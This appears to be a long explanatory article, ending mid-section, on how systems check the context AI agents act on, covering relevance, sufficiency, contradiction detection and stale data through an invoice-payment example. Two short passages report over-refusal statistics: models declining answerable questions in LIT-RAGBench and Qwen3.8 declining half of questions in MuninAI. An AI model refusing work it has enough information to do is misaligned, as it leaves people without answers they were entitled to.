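# Verifying the context that AI agents act on: consistency, relevance and completeness across sources

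## What does an AI agent act on, and what should be checked?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a task by calling tools. For example, it might query a database, read the result and choose the next step, repeating this until it finishes. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". At each step, the model chooses its next action using only its context, which is the text and images it receives, and what it retained from training. If the context contains the wrong price, the agent will usually pay the wrong price. Context verification means checking, before the agent acts, whether this material is relevant to the decision, whether its parts agree, whether it still matches its sources and whether anything is missing.

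Suppliers' invoices are one example of what an agent might act on. Suppose a supplier has delivered 400 air filters and sends the agent a scanned invoice for €10,000, or €25 a filter. Before paying, the agent should consult the contract and its amendments, the purchase order, the warehouse's delivery record, and the supplier register, which holds the bank details. Accountants call the core of this job a three-way match, in which the invoice, order and delivery record must agree. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a match among its 24 synthetic tasks for agents, with a variant in which a correction to the delivery receipt arrives partway through.

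### How the context comes together

Some of the context is in place before any invoice arrives. The developer writes a system prompt containing the standing instructions, which for this agent would include the amount above which a person must approve a payment. Descriptions of the available tools follow, and then the task with the scanned invoice. Some models process the image directly, but other systems convert the scan to text first, and the model then cannot detect a digit that the conversion got wrong.

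The contract is stored among thousands of others, so the agent has to search for it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection for passages and gives them to a model to answer from. Many RAG systems search by embedding. A separate model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and the search returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Closeness in meaning is a rough guide to which passages are relevant. Two suppliers' contracts written on the same template will have nearly the same embedding, while an amendment that only replaces "clause 7.2" may resemble neither the contract nor a question about filter prices. Anthropic describes a growing alternative, "just in time" retrieval, in which the agent keeps only file paths, links or stored queries and loads the documents when it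 needs them.

The order, the delivery record and the register entry arrive as tool observations, the results of calls to the company's systems. Each records a single moment and stays in the context after that moment has passed. Such calls increasingly run over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched with *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* in 2024. The Model Context Protocol website defines it as an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to external systems. A company puts its data behind an MCP server, and any application with an MCP client can use it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits. A connector only supplies access. Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, calls the remaining work "context assembly", which means deciding what enters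 the context, in what order, with what priority and with how much trust.

In *Context engineering* (2026), a guide for developers, Isabella He observes that tool results, user messages and the model's own reasoning accumulate as the loop runs. To manage this, agents replace old history with a summary and write notes to files that they read back later. Unless the system stored a date with it, a note from March that this supplier charges €25 can look the same as a new reading when the agent reads it in September.

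An agent's context can rarely include everything. Models have a maximum context length, and well before they reach it, they recall what is in the context less accurately, an effect that Anthropic calls context rot. The system therefore has to select what to include, and it can lose needed information even when the search found all of it. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) examined cases where the search had found every passage needed to answer a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. In 27% of these cases, the system lost the answer while fitting the passages into a limited space.

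### Relevance, consistency, sufficiency, completeness

An item is relevant if it bears on the decision. If the search returns the contract of another supplier with a similar name, that contract is irrelevant. The items in the context are consistent if they can all be true together. An invoice that charges €27 a filter is inconsistent with a purchase order that sets the price at €25.

Completeness means that the context includes every available source that could change the right decision. Suppose a contract sets a unit price of €25, an amendment lowered it to €22 from July, and the agent's search did not return the amendment. The purchase order also lists the old price, so the documents the agent retrieved are consistent. The agent pays €10,000 when the company owes €8,800.

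Information can also become outdated after the agent reads it. Drift is a change in a source, a tool or the world after the system last checked it. For example, the agent reads €25 in the purchase order, a buyer corrects the order to €24, and the agent pays using the stale figure, meaning one that no longer matches its source.

Sufficiency is the property that people most easily mistake for completeness. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context *C* as sufficient for a question *Q* if and only if there exists an answer *A′* that is plausible for *Q* given the information in *C*. This test doesn't require knowing the true answer, so it is usable while a system is running, but it expressly allows a context that supports a wrong answer. For example, the papers on the filters are sufficient for paying €10,000 when the amendment is missing.

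The properties come apart in both directions:

| Situation | Relevant | Consistent | Sufficient | Complete | Up to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another supplier's contract lies among the right papers | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Invoice at €27, order at €25 | yes | no | only if a rule settles which price prevails | yes | yes |
| The warehouse has not yet recorded the delivery | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
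| A buyer corrected the order after the agent read it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The search missed the amendment | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

When the delivery is unrecorded, the agent has every document that exists and still cannot decide. More searching will not help, so it should wait or ask. Joren and colleagues count "incomplete" information as a reason to call context insufficient, but they mean a gap that is evident from the question, such as a missing delivery record when the question is about a payment, and a missing amendment is not evident in this way.

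Information that changes mid-task causes problems for agents even when someone tells them about the change. Zhu and colleagues ran fifteen models on the same tasks twice, once with the final information from the start and once with an outdated item that was explicitly corrected during the task. Of 360 model-task pairs, 52 succeeded with the final information but failed with the correction, and 20 did the reverse. They ran each condition only once, so some of the differences in both directions must be due to chance, but the overall effect is clearly negative. In a real payments office, the correction may never reach the agent.

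### Why checking the answer does not expose the context

The usual safeguard in RAG systems is to test the answer against the context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard measure, faithfulness:

faithfulness = (number of output statements that the context entails) ÷ (number of output statements)

The calculation has two inputs, the answer and the context. "The company owes €10,000" follows from the contract, the order and the invoice, so it scores 1. The amendment is in neither input, so the score would be the same whether or not it existed. A formal version of this argument covers missing sources in general. A stale price in the context doesn't lower the score either, because the calculation compares the answer only with the context.

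In *Re:CAP*, Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about evaluation tools in production at JPMorgan Chase. Their example is a research assistant that answers a question about a central-bank decision from the policy statement and the main wire story. The answer is fluent and faithful to those sources, but it misses much of what mattered because the assistant overlooked the new economic projections, the recorded dissents and the press-conference transcript, all of which are in the same collection.

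*PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) measured how one model's behavior differs depending on whether it is shown the evidence it needs. The model answered questions about research papers and had to cite the page containing the evidence, but it saw only four pages of each paper, chosen by a selector. In 52 of 97 cases, those four included at least one correct page, and the model gave 48 citations, of which 45 were correct. In the other 45 cases, they included no correct page. The instructions allowed the model to return nothing, and it did so 14 times. It cited a wrong page 24 times and a correct one 7 times, helped by an index of tables and figures. Checking only the blank answers would therefore have missed most of the cases in which the selector left out the evidence.

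Chauhan also checked the answers against the pages they cited. Among the multiple-choice answers, 22 of the 25 that the cited text supported were correct, as were 15 of the 16 that it did not support, so support and correctness were nearly unrelated in this sample. The sample is small, and a model may have been trained on a published paper, but not on a private contract. Showing the model each whole paper instead of selected pages fixed the problem of missing pages, and took a median of about 19,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). A company can do the same with one contract and its amendments if it knows which documents those are.

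Faithfulness scores also reward answers that say little, even when the context is complete. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, had models explain decisions in Formula 1 races, where timing data make it possible to list every fact that a good explanation should contain. On the Portuguese questions, the model with the highest share of supported statements (89%) covered only 46% of the relevant facts and came last once coverage counted. Santillana could calculate coverage only because the list of facts was complete. An accounts department can write such a list for the fields of an invoice, but would struggle to list every document that might alter a contract.

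Completeness differs from relevance and consistency because it concerns information that is missing from the context. A checker that compares an invoice with an order may make a mistake, but it has both documents. To catch drift, the system must go back to the source, but it knows which source to check. If no search returned an amendment, the system has neither its text nor its location. Sufficiency, like relevance and consistency, concerns what is present, since the test looks only at the question and the context. In work on search engines, *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) makes a similar distinction between whether each retrieved document is relevant and whether the retrieved set contains the information needed.

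*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a system that reads the records of failed agent runs and proposes repairs to the agent's instructions and knowledge base. The system has to decide whether the needed content is missing and must be written, or exists but is wrong. In an experiment at Amazon, it chose correctly 33% of the time when it had only the records, and 83% when it could also open the underlying files (the paper's abstract gives 96% for the latter).

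### How often the context is at fault

Several studies make it plausible that a large share of agent failures begins in the context, though no count of real deployments settles what the share is. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts failed runs into ten types, three of which concern context: the agent uses irrelevant or invalid material, lacks essential information, or overlooks information it had. Only the last is a fault of the model alone, and better context checks would do little for it. The types are hard to tell apart afterwards, which is a fair argument for checking context beforehand. When asked to diagnose failures directly, GPT-5.1, the best model tested, was right 18% of the time, and the paper's more structured method reached between 28% and 54% on the paper's own test set.

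One worked case in Zhao and colleagues is similar to the filters. An invoice for $45,000 matches its purchase order, but the review threshold in the agent's context is out of date. Comparing the business documents finds no error because the error is in the agent's instructions, which can go out of date like any other source.

Bousetouane tested the influence of context more directly, by keeping the model fixed and changing only its context. Agents built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 handled customer support, health-insurance claims and contract drafting in 300 conversations of 25 turns each. Moving from a poor context (vague role, weak tool descriptions, little evidence) to a structured one raised the overall behaviour score from 3.15 to 5.49 out of 10 and cut critical failures from 4.11 to 1.33 per conversation. Agents also tended to be better at not making things up when their context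 scored higher for supplying evidence (r = 0.63).

The first result is the stronger one. The poor contexts were poor in many respects at once, so the correlation cannot isolate the effect of evidence, and panels of language models from the same evaluation software graded both the context and the behaviour. A higher context score also did not guarantee better behaviour. In a third version with added safety rules, the context score rose again, from 8.08 to 8.68, while the behaviour score slipped to 5.16.

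### Measuring the context before the model runs

Engineers at American Express have described a research prototype, Context Inspector, that applies this idea to single requests. It runs after the system has assembled the context and before the model receives it. It calculates six numbers and lets the request through only if all six pass.

| Measure | Calculation | Default threshold in the sample code |
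|---|---|---|
| Coverage | share of the required aspects of an answer that the passages cover | at least 0.80 |
| Token utilisation | tokens in the passages ÷ token budget | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| Source starvation | share of required sources with too few passages | 0 |
| Contradiction density | conflicting pairs ÷ all pairs of passages | 0 |
| Freshness | average of e^(−λ × age in days), weighted by relevance | at least 0.70 |
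| Policy admissibility | share of passages that the task and the user's role permit | 1 |

Four passages form six pairs, so a single conflict gives a density of 0.17 and stops the request. Keeping the six numbers separate is sensible because a developer can see which one failed. American Express offers only synthetic examples and reports no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how many bad contexts the gate would catch or how many good ones it would block. The gate also checks only the retrieved passages, which take up about 18,000 tokens of a 128,000-token window in the article's illustration. It would not check the system prompt for an outdated review threshold.

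In the filter invoice example, suppose the contract is two years old, the order 20 days, the delivery record five, the invoice two and the register entry one, all equally relevant. With the article's λ of 0.01, freshness is 0.75 and the documents pass the gate. If the order were 60 days old, freshness would be 0.69 and they would fail, although every document is still in force. A price change an hour ago would barely affect the score. The article offers a better variant for documents with explicit validity dates, but the sample gate uses age.

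Coverage and starvation are the measures closest to completeness, and both depend on a list of required sources that the developer writes. If the list is empty, the sample code returns a perfect coverage score. If it names contract, order, delivery record, invoice and register, the filter payment passes even though the amendment is missing, because one passage from the original contract satisfies the requirement for a contract. If the developer added "amendment" to the list, the gate would stop this payment, but it would also stop every payment under a contract that has never been amended, unless someone could supply the number of amendments to each contract.

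## How can a system judge whether retrieved material is relevant and sufficient?

To check the €25 on the invoice, the agent searches the company's documents for the unit price of this supplier's air filters, and the search returns five passages. The system can then check whether each passage is relevant to the question and whether the five together contain enough information to answer it. The older tools check only relevance, which is a poor guide to sufficiency.

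### Three ways to score relevance

The search itself supplies the cheapest score. It compares the directions of two embeddings, u for the question and v for the passage:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

The system calculates v once, when it stores the passage, so it can search millions of passages in a fraction of a second. But the model produces v without the question as input, so v has to summarise the passage for every question anyone might ask, and a clause on filter deliveries can score as high as the clause on filter prices. The score also only ranks passages against each other. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) points out that a web cache reports a miss when it lacks a page, whereas a semantic search always returns its few highest-scoring passages, even if the answer isn't in the collection.

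A cross-encoder takes the question and one passage as a single text and returns a score for the pair. It can therefore connect "price" in the question with "€25 per unit" in the passage. The system can't compute these scores in advance and must run the model once for every pair, so developers usually use embedding search to pick a few dozen candidates and the cross-encoder to rerank them.

The mistakes a cross-encoder makes depend on its training. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, trained one with 770 million parameters to score question-passage pairs from −1 to 1. Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, estimated how much each word contributed to the scores and found that the model mostly matches names. For the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", the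 word "Henry" raised the score by 0.15 when the passage was Feilden's own article and lowered it by 0.28 when the passage was about mitochondria. A correct passage for "Who directed Titanic?" scored low. The analysis covers only nine examples, but it is consistent with a broader result that the model was undecided on 88% of a set of science questions, which rarely name a person. Such a grader would distinguish this supplier's papers from another supplier's, but it might not distinguish the current contract from an expired one.

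The third option is to ask a language model whether the passage helps to answer the question. This needs no training data, and the prompt can include rules such as "ignore expired contracts". It requires a model call per passage, or one longer call for the whole set. Yan and colleagues found in 2024 that ChatGPT graded passages less accurately than their much smaller trained model, though today's models are far stronger. All three methods usually grade passages one at a time, so they miss cases where every passage is relevant but the set lacks a fact needed for the answer.

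### What irrelevant passages do

Filtering is worthwhile because irrelevant passages make answers worse, especially when they are on the right topic. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that adding one such passage lowered answer quality by 13.5% on questions that chain three facts and by 14.4% on questions that chain four.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, studied much longer contexts of 128,000 tokens. They hid one passage containing the answer among distractors and varied the share that were "hard", meaning on topic but without the answer. The rest were random Wikipedia passages or a repeated filler sentence. Most of the loss in accuracy occurred while the share of hard distractors was still small. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, raising the share from zero to 10% caused 58% of the total loss.

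Their explanation is that passages compete for a fixed amount of the model's attention:

attention on the right passage = 1 ÷ (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

Here a is the pull that the distractors would exert if all were easy, b the pull if all were hard, and c the pull of the rest of the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, a hard distractor pulled about 340 times as strongly per token as an easy one. At p = 10%, the hard ones already account for about 97% of the distractors' pull, so adding more or removing half of them changes little. When Gao and colleagues cut the context from 131,000 tokens to 47,000, removing hard distractors had almost the same effect as removing random ones. Which ones they removed mattered only once the hard share came close to zero.

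They conclude that developers should prioritize precision over recall. That is risky for an agent that pays invoices, because a threshold strict enough to exclude every similar contract may also exclude an amendment that only reads "replace clause 7.2". Their main results come from three open models with 7 to 80 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may perform better.

Poor retrieval can be worse than none. In *MuninAI* (2026), adding a fixed set of five retrieved abstracts to the prompt lowered the scores of three open models by 0.18 to 0.31 compared with no retrieval. Qwen3.8 declined to answer 50% of the questions with the abstracts and 4% without them. When the search missed the right document, the model responded as if the question could not be answered. The benchmark counts this as a failure because the model could have answered from memory. Declining would be correct if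 the question were about a price in a private contract, which no model has memorised.

### Searching again after a poor grade

Yan and colleagues built a cross-encoder to decide when a system should search again. Their method, corrective retrieval (CRAG), scores each retrieved document and compares the scores with two thresholds. The thresholds were 0.59 and −0.99 for PopQA, a set of questions about people and other named things.

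- If at least one document scores above the upper threshold, the retrieval counts as correct. The system splits the documents into strips of a few sentences, scores each strip and keeps the relevant ones.
- If every document scores below the lower threshold, the retrieval counts as incorrect. The system discards the documents, rewrites the question as keywords and searches the web.
- In all other cases the retrieval counts as ambiguous, and the system uses both the refined documents and the web results.

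In Yalavarthi's reproduction, CRAG raised accuracy on 1,385 PopQA questions from 51.4% to 54.4% without making any new searches. Adding a Wikipedia search lowered accuracy to 53.2%. Selecting strips of text and discarding bad documents may have helped, but CRAG could also draw on several documents per question, while the baseline used only one. These are single runs with a small model, so differences of a point or two mean little.

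The grades did carry information. Accuracy was 78% after a "correct" grade, 19% after "ambiguous" and 36% after "incorrect", where the model answered from memory. But on questions about a person's religion, accuracy was 5% even though the most common grade was "correct". Yalavarthi suggests that the passages were on topic but did not contain the answer.

A web search won't find a private contract, so the agent's second search would have to use another company system. The rule for "correct" is a bigger problem, because one good document is enough to stop the search and the original contract qualifies.

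### Sufficient context

Joren and colleagues consider a context sufficient if, taken as a whole, it supports a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Their rules for difficult cases allow a reader to combine facts from several passages but not to invent a link between them, so "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. If the context allows several answers, it must also contain the information needed to choose between them. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish the country, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but another passage mentioning that Ali took a train to Marseille would settle it. By the same rule, a contract that lists standard filters at €25 and fine filters at €31 is insufficient until the order shows which grade the company bought.

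To apply the test automatically, Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition, one worked example, the question and the context, and asked for a label. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases, and on 87% without the worked example. A cheaper 24-billion-parameter model reached 88%. For that model, they split the context into chunks of 1,600 tokens and counted the whole context as sufficient if the model labelled any one chunk sufficient. This method fails when a question needs facts from different chunks, such as the contract price from one and the delivered quantity from another.

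Models from 2024 often answered wrongly when the context was labelled insufficient, and retrieval made them less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. The rate fell from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Chen and colleagues cite another result from this work, in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context. They don't name the model, and the result may not hold for others.

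The leading models still answered correctly in 35–62% of the cases where the context was insufficient, through memory, inference or luck. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against always abstaining when the rater returns "insufficient". They combined the rater's label with the model's own confidence, which raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10%. A payments agent would lose fewer correct answers by always abstaining, because it could guess a private price correctly only by luck.

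### Can a cheaper check do the same job?

Chen and colleagues tested whether relevance graders can replace a sufficiency rater. They built pairs of cases, one sufficient and one not, making the insufficient case by swapping a needed passage for a related one, deleting a needed passage, or pairing a passage with a similar question that it doesn't answer. They then measured the fraction of pairs in which a grader scored the sufficient case higher, which would be 0.5 for a grader that guessed.

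| Grader | Average over six datasets | Needed passage deleted | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder from CRAG | 0.632 | 0.549 | 39 ms |
| Yes-or-no prompt to a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 0.664 | 0.500 | 32 ms |
| UPR, which scores how well a passage predicts the question | 0.721 | 0.699 | 25 ms |
| Self-RAG, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to grade passages | 0.746 | 0.644 | 44 ms |
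| OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna with the prompt of Joren and colleagues | 0.784 | 0.676 | one API call |
| RINSE, the method of Chen and colleagues | 0.837 | 0.773 | 37 ms |

RINSE adds up three scores. The first measures whether the passages cover every part of the question, the second whether any passage contains text that looks like an answer, and the third whether a small language model's internal state, after reading the passages together, resembles its state on sufficient cases. RINSE's lead over GPT-6 Luna is partly due to GPT-6 Luna returning only yes or no. It gave both cases the same label in 26–57% of pairs, and each tie counted as half. The 0.784 was measured on pairs, so it can't be compared with the 93% that Gemini reached on single cases.

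A grader's score depends heavily on how the test creates its insufficient cases. A simple count of the words shared by question and passage scored 0.993 when the unanswerable questions were unrelated to the passage, but 0.573 when people had written them about the passage. A grader's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of unanswerable question the test used.

RINSE was tested as a gate in front of twelve small and medium-sized models. With it, the models answered 51% of cases where the material was insufficient, down from 64%, and 78% of cases where it was sufficient, down from 86%. This is a real improvement, but RINSE still lets through about half of the insufficient cases, so it could not authorise payments alone.

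### Checking a proposed answer with SURE-RAG

Another approach is to draft an answer first and then check whether the evidence justifies it. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) classifies the evidence as supporting the answer, refuting it, or insufficient. Evidence also counts as insufficient when the passages conflict and nothing settles the conflict. The system gives the answer only if the evidence supports it.

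A cross-encoder first reads the question, the proposed answer and one passage, and estimates the probabilities that the passage supports the answer, refutes it or is neutral. The difficulty lies in combining these estimates. If the system takes the highest support score, one convincing passage can hide a missing fact. If it takes the average, several neutral passages can drown out a clear refutation. SURE-RAG instead calculates several features of the whole set, such as the strongest support, the strongest refutation and the amount of disagreement, and a simple trained classifier turns them into a label. It then calculates

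s = P(supported) − β × u

where u measures the uncertainty in the evidence and β sets how heavily it counts. The system answers if the label is "supported" and s reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on cases built from HotpotQA by removing evidence or changing the answer. SURE-RAG scored 0.91 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights the three labels equally. Averaging the passage scores gave 0.65, and using GPT-4o as a judge gave 0.73. A single cross-encoder that read all the passages at once scored 0.89, so most of the benefit seems to come from assessing the passages together. When SURE-RAG answered only the 30% of cases with the highest scores, 16% of its answers lacked support, compared with 26% for averaging. It had no advantage over averaging when it answered 70% of cases.

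These results may not carry over to real documents. Removing the features for conflict, disagreement or coverage barely changed the score, while removing the uncertainty of the search scores lowered it to 0.84. On HaluBench, a set of more natural answers with and without hallucinations, the order reversed, with GPT-4o scoring 0.74 at finding unsafe answers and SURE-RAG 0.33. The method also has no step that interprets one passage in light of another, which some claims require. For example, "The company owes €10,000" follows from a price in the contract and a quantity in the delivery record, but neither document supports the total by itself.

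### When models abstain and when they don't

A system could skip separate graders and instruct the model to abstain when the evidence is inadequate, but whether this works depends on why it is inadequate.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on the same questions with different sets of five passages. In the "missing" condition, all five were search results without the answer. In the "misleading" condition, one passage contained a wrong answer that Setiawan had planted, for example by replacing the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer. The models were told to abstain if the context was insufficient. They answered at most 1% of the questions when evidence was missing, but an average of 42% when it was misleading, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name.

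Asking the models to first consider whether the passages were sufficient only reduced the 42% to 38%. Comparing the answer with the one the model gave from memory, without any passages, reduced it to 13%, but the share of questions answered from good evidence fell from 79% to 33%. This comparison also wouldn't help with a private contract, because the procedure accepts the context whenever the model has no confident answer from memory.

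The near-perfect result for missing evidence seems to depend on how obvious the gap is. Chen and colleagues gave their twelve models a similar instruction, but the models still answered 40–99% of the insufficient cases, probably because these were near misses, in which much of the evidence was present or the question closely matched the passage. A search among contracts written from the same template will mostly return near misses.

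#### Questions that the evidence covers in part

In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked models three-part questions and supplied material for one, two or all of the parts. Across 30 cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and to say what it did not cover reduced these rates to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama. The sentence is easy to add and worth including in any such system.

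The remaining errors were subtler, with the models overstating the material. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". In a payments office, "usually €25" might become "€25". Such additions affected 2% and 8% of the covered parts with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, and 17% and 19% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 judging the same answers. Mohammadi's own blind labels often differed from both judges on this point, so the true rate is uncertain.

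#### Evidence that narrows the answer without settling it

A passage can also be accurate but too general to answer the question. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked models which disease a drug treats, giving them pages that named the exact disease, only its family (such as "hyperlipidemia" for familial hyperlipidemia), or neither. The models could choose one of five diseases or decline to answer. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average rate of declining was 13.8 percentage points lower with family-only pages than with pages that named neither, after adjusting for results on each question without a page. When the models answered, they were right 84–95% of the time if the page named the exact disease, but only 45–59% of the time if it named just the family.

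An editing experiment provides strong evidence that the family name causes this. On 130 pages, Rayeed and colleagues either replaced the disease's name with its family's name or deleted the sentence. Abstention was 17.4 points lower with the family name than with the sentence deleted. The effect varied between models, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly showed it in the main comparison. The effect appeared again in questions about which species eat or pollinate which others.

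The obvious remedies helped little. The models were often highly confident in their wrong guesses, and a 14-billion-parameter model was no more precise than the 7-billion-parameter version. An instruction to decline to answer when the page gave only a broad category raised abstention by 15 points on those pages, but also by 9 points on pages that gave the exact answer.

Such evidence is still useful because it shows where to look next. Given the correct disease family, a medical classification produced a list that contained the answer 98.5% of the time and typically had 14 diseases. Finding the right family on the page was much harder, and the full procedure recovered the answer in 27% of cases. An invoice agent may have an easier task. If the contract sets a price for "filters of class B" and the order gives only a part number, the supplier's catalogue can show whether the part belongs to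 that class, and the agent should check it before choosing a price.

#### Larger models

Most of these experiments used small models, and there is less evidence on the strongest ones. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that frontier models abstained on only 19–41% of questions that lacked essential information, although they did well on the solvable ones. It also found that a model can detect that information is missing and still answer, and that further training reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. *RefusalBench* (2025) covered more than 30 model variants, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. According to Setiawan, they refused correctly less than half the time when the evidence came from several documents.

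Models also still make the opposite error of declining questions that they have enough information to answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), the large open model Qwen3-235B declined 12% of such questions, and Claude showed the strongest tendency to do this. Greater size therefore doesn't guarantee good abstention. But Mohammadi's result suggests that a capable model with a clear instruction handles obvious gaps well, so the remaining problem is gaps that the model doesn't detect.

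### When the context is sufficient and the answer is wrong

The missing amendment is a gap of this kind. The agent asks what unit price applies to the filters, and the search returns the original contract, which states €25, but not the amendment, which set the price at €22 from July. Each check would work as designed and still accept the outdated price. The embedding score is high, and a cross-encoder or a language model would grade the clause as relevant. CRAG would count the retrieval as correct and not search again. Joren and colleagues' rater should label the context sufficient, since €25 is a plausible answer given the contract. SURE-RAG should label "€25" as supported and let the agent answer.

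A better grader would not help, because the amendment is missing from its input, just as it was missing from the faithfulness score's input. Like Setiawan's misleading passages, the old contract is fluent, relevant and wrong, but it contains no odd detail that a careful reader might notice.

The developer can change the question to "What price applies after all amendments, and how many amendments are there?" The original contract doesn't answer this, so a sufficiency rater can detect that information is missing. The agent then needs a source that lists the amendments, such as a contracts database that numbers them. If the database shows one amendment, the agent can look for it by number. If nobody has entered the amendment, the context again appears sufficient, and the company overpays.

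## How are contradictions between written sources found and resolved?

Suppose the search does return the amendment. The context now contains two prices for the same filters, €25 and €22, both from relevant passages. The system has to notice that they disagree and work out which price applies. Most methods split the passages into claims, pair claims about the same thing and the same period, test each pair for contradiction, and then resolve the conflict or report it.

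### Splitting passages into claims

A claim is a statement that can be true or false by itself. The sentence "Standard filters cost €25 each until 30 June" contains a product, a price and a period. If a careless split into claims drops the period, the resulting claim, "Standard filters cost €25", appears to contradict a July price of €22.

Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues (2026) tested a rule-based splitter on this step in *ProvenanceGuard*. It recovered 94% of the 263 claims in a reference list, but produced 382 claims in total. The extra claims only add work. More worryingly, just 56% of the matched claims containing a value, such as a number, date or identifier, preserved it exactly. The reference list was also machine-made, so these figures measure agreement between two methods.

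A claim read on its own can also be unclear about its subject. "The supervisor shall approve all requests" might refer to leave, overtime or purchases. *CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looks for contradictions in an organisation's policies. It uses a language model to add a sentence to each clause saying what the clause does and whom it covers. With these sentences added, the search's first 20 results included a matching clause for 98% of the contradictions planted in a university's regulations, up from 74%. For a local government's policies, the share barely changed, from 80% to 81%.

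### Choosing which pairs to compare

In the definition used by As Sami and colleagues, two clauses contradict each other if some situation falls under both and no single course of action satisfies both. A leave rule for faculty and a stricter one for temporary staff don't conflict, because no employee falls under both. A price of €25 until June and a price of €22 from July don't conflict either. But if the original contract sets the €25 price without an end date and a second document sets the €22 price, the two conflict for July deliveries. The reader can resolve that conflict only by knowing that the second document amends the first.

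The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of items:

pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Checking 20 passages against each other for contradictions means comparing 190 pairs. If each passage contains five claims, comparing all 100 claims means 4,950 pairs. This is feasible for one invoice but not for a whole archive. The 1,755 clauses of the local government's policies form about 1.5 million pairs, so CLASH compares each clause only with its 25 nearest neighbours by embedding, which leaves about 31,000 pairs. A small language model then narrows these to 490, and a larger one examines each in turn, which took GPT-5.1 73 seconds.

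Every such filter can discard a real contradiction, because the opposing clause may use different words. To reduce this risk, CLASH has a model write an imaginary clause that would contradict the given one, and ranks the neighbours partly by how close they are to it. With this method, an opposing clause appeared in the first 20 results for 88% of contradictions in the local government's policies, up from 81%.

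### Testing a pair

The less expensive way to check two texts for contradictions is a natural-language inference model, a small classifier that labels the second text as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. A large language model can also make this check. *LegalWiz* (2025) describes inference models as fast but brittle and language models as better at nuance but expensive, and combines them. Its inference model passes on the pairs it labels contradictory or cannot classify confidently, and GPT-4o then judges whether both statements can be true at the same time.

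As Sami and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on contradictions that they had written into real policies:

| Test | Local government: found, of 100 | False alarms | University: found, of 50 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference model (DeBERTa) | 62 | 41 | 38 | 74 |
| GPT-5.1, reading the two clauses alone | 81 | 29 | 43 | 29 |
| GPT-5.1, reading five clauses on either side as well | 76 | 5 | 43 | 6 |

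The surrounding text helps because policies often state a general rule in one clause and its exception in the next. Other models, when given a whole document and asked for all its contradictions, raised seven or eight false alarms for every real contradiction. Giving the model search tools didn't help.

The main weakness, which matters for invoices, is in finding contradictions between documents. In the local government's policies, the models found only 55–59% of these, compared with 82–94% of the contradictions within one document. CLASH also found five genuine contradictions in unaltered documents, three in the university's regulations and two in a US federal agency's personnel policies, but the number it missed there is unknown.

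ConflictRAG, a system by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), checks all ten pairs of the five documents that a search returns for a question. A small classifier compares the embeddings of each pair, and a language model checks the pair if the classifier's confidence is below 0.7. On a test set with planted conflicts, the system found 85.6% of the conflicts (recall), and 92.1% of the conflicts it flagged were real (precision).

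The classifier labelled 73% of the pairs itself and passed the rest to the language model, which cut the cost by 62%. On 5,000 pairs, the combination labelled 90.8% correctly for $12.80, while the language model alone reached 95.1% for $34 and the classifier alone reached 89.2% at no cost. Adding the language model to the classifier raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, probably because the classifier was confident in many of its mistakes and never passed those pairs on. An accounts department should use the language model for every pair, since it costs less than a cent per pair.

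### Contradictions that no pair reveals

Suppose the company orders 100 units in all, and its records show 60 delivered to Leeds and 50 delivered to York. If both deliveries belong to this order and the supplier sent no more than the company ordered, these three statements can't all be true, because 60 + 50 = 110. A pairwise test misses the contradiction because any two of the statements are consistent with each other.

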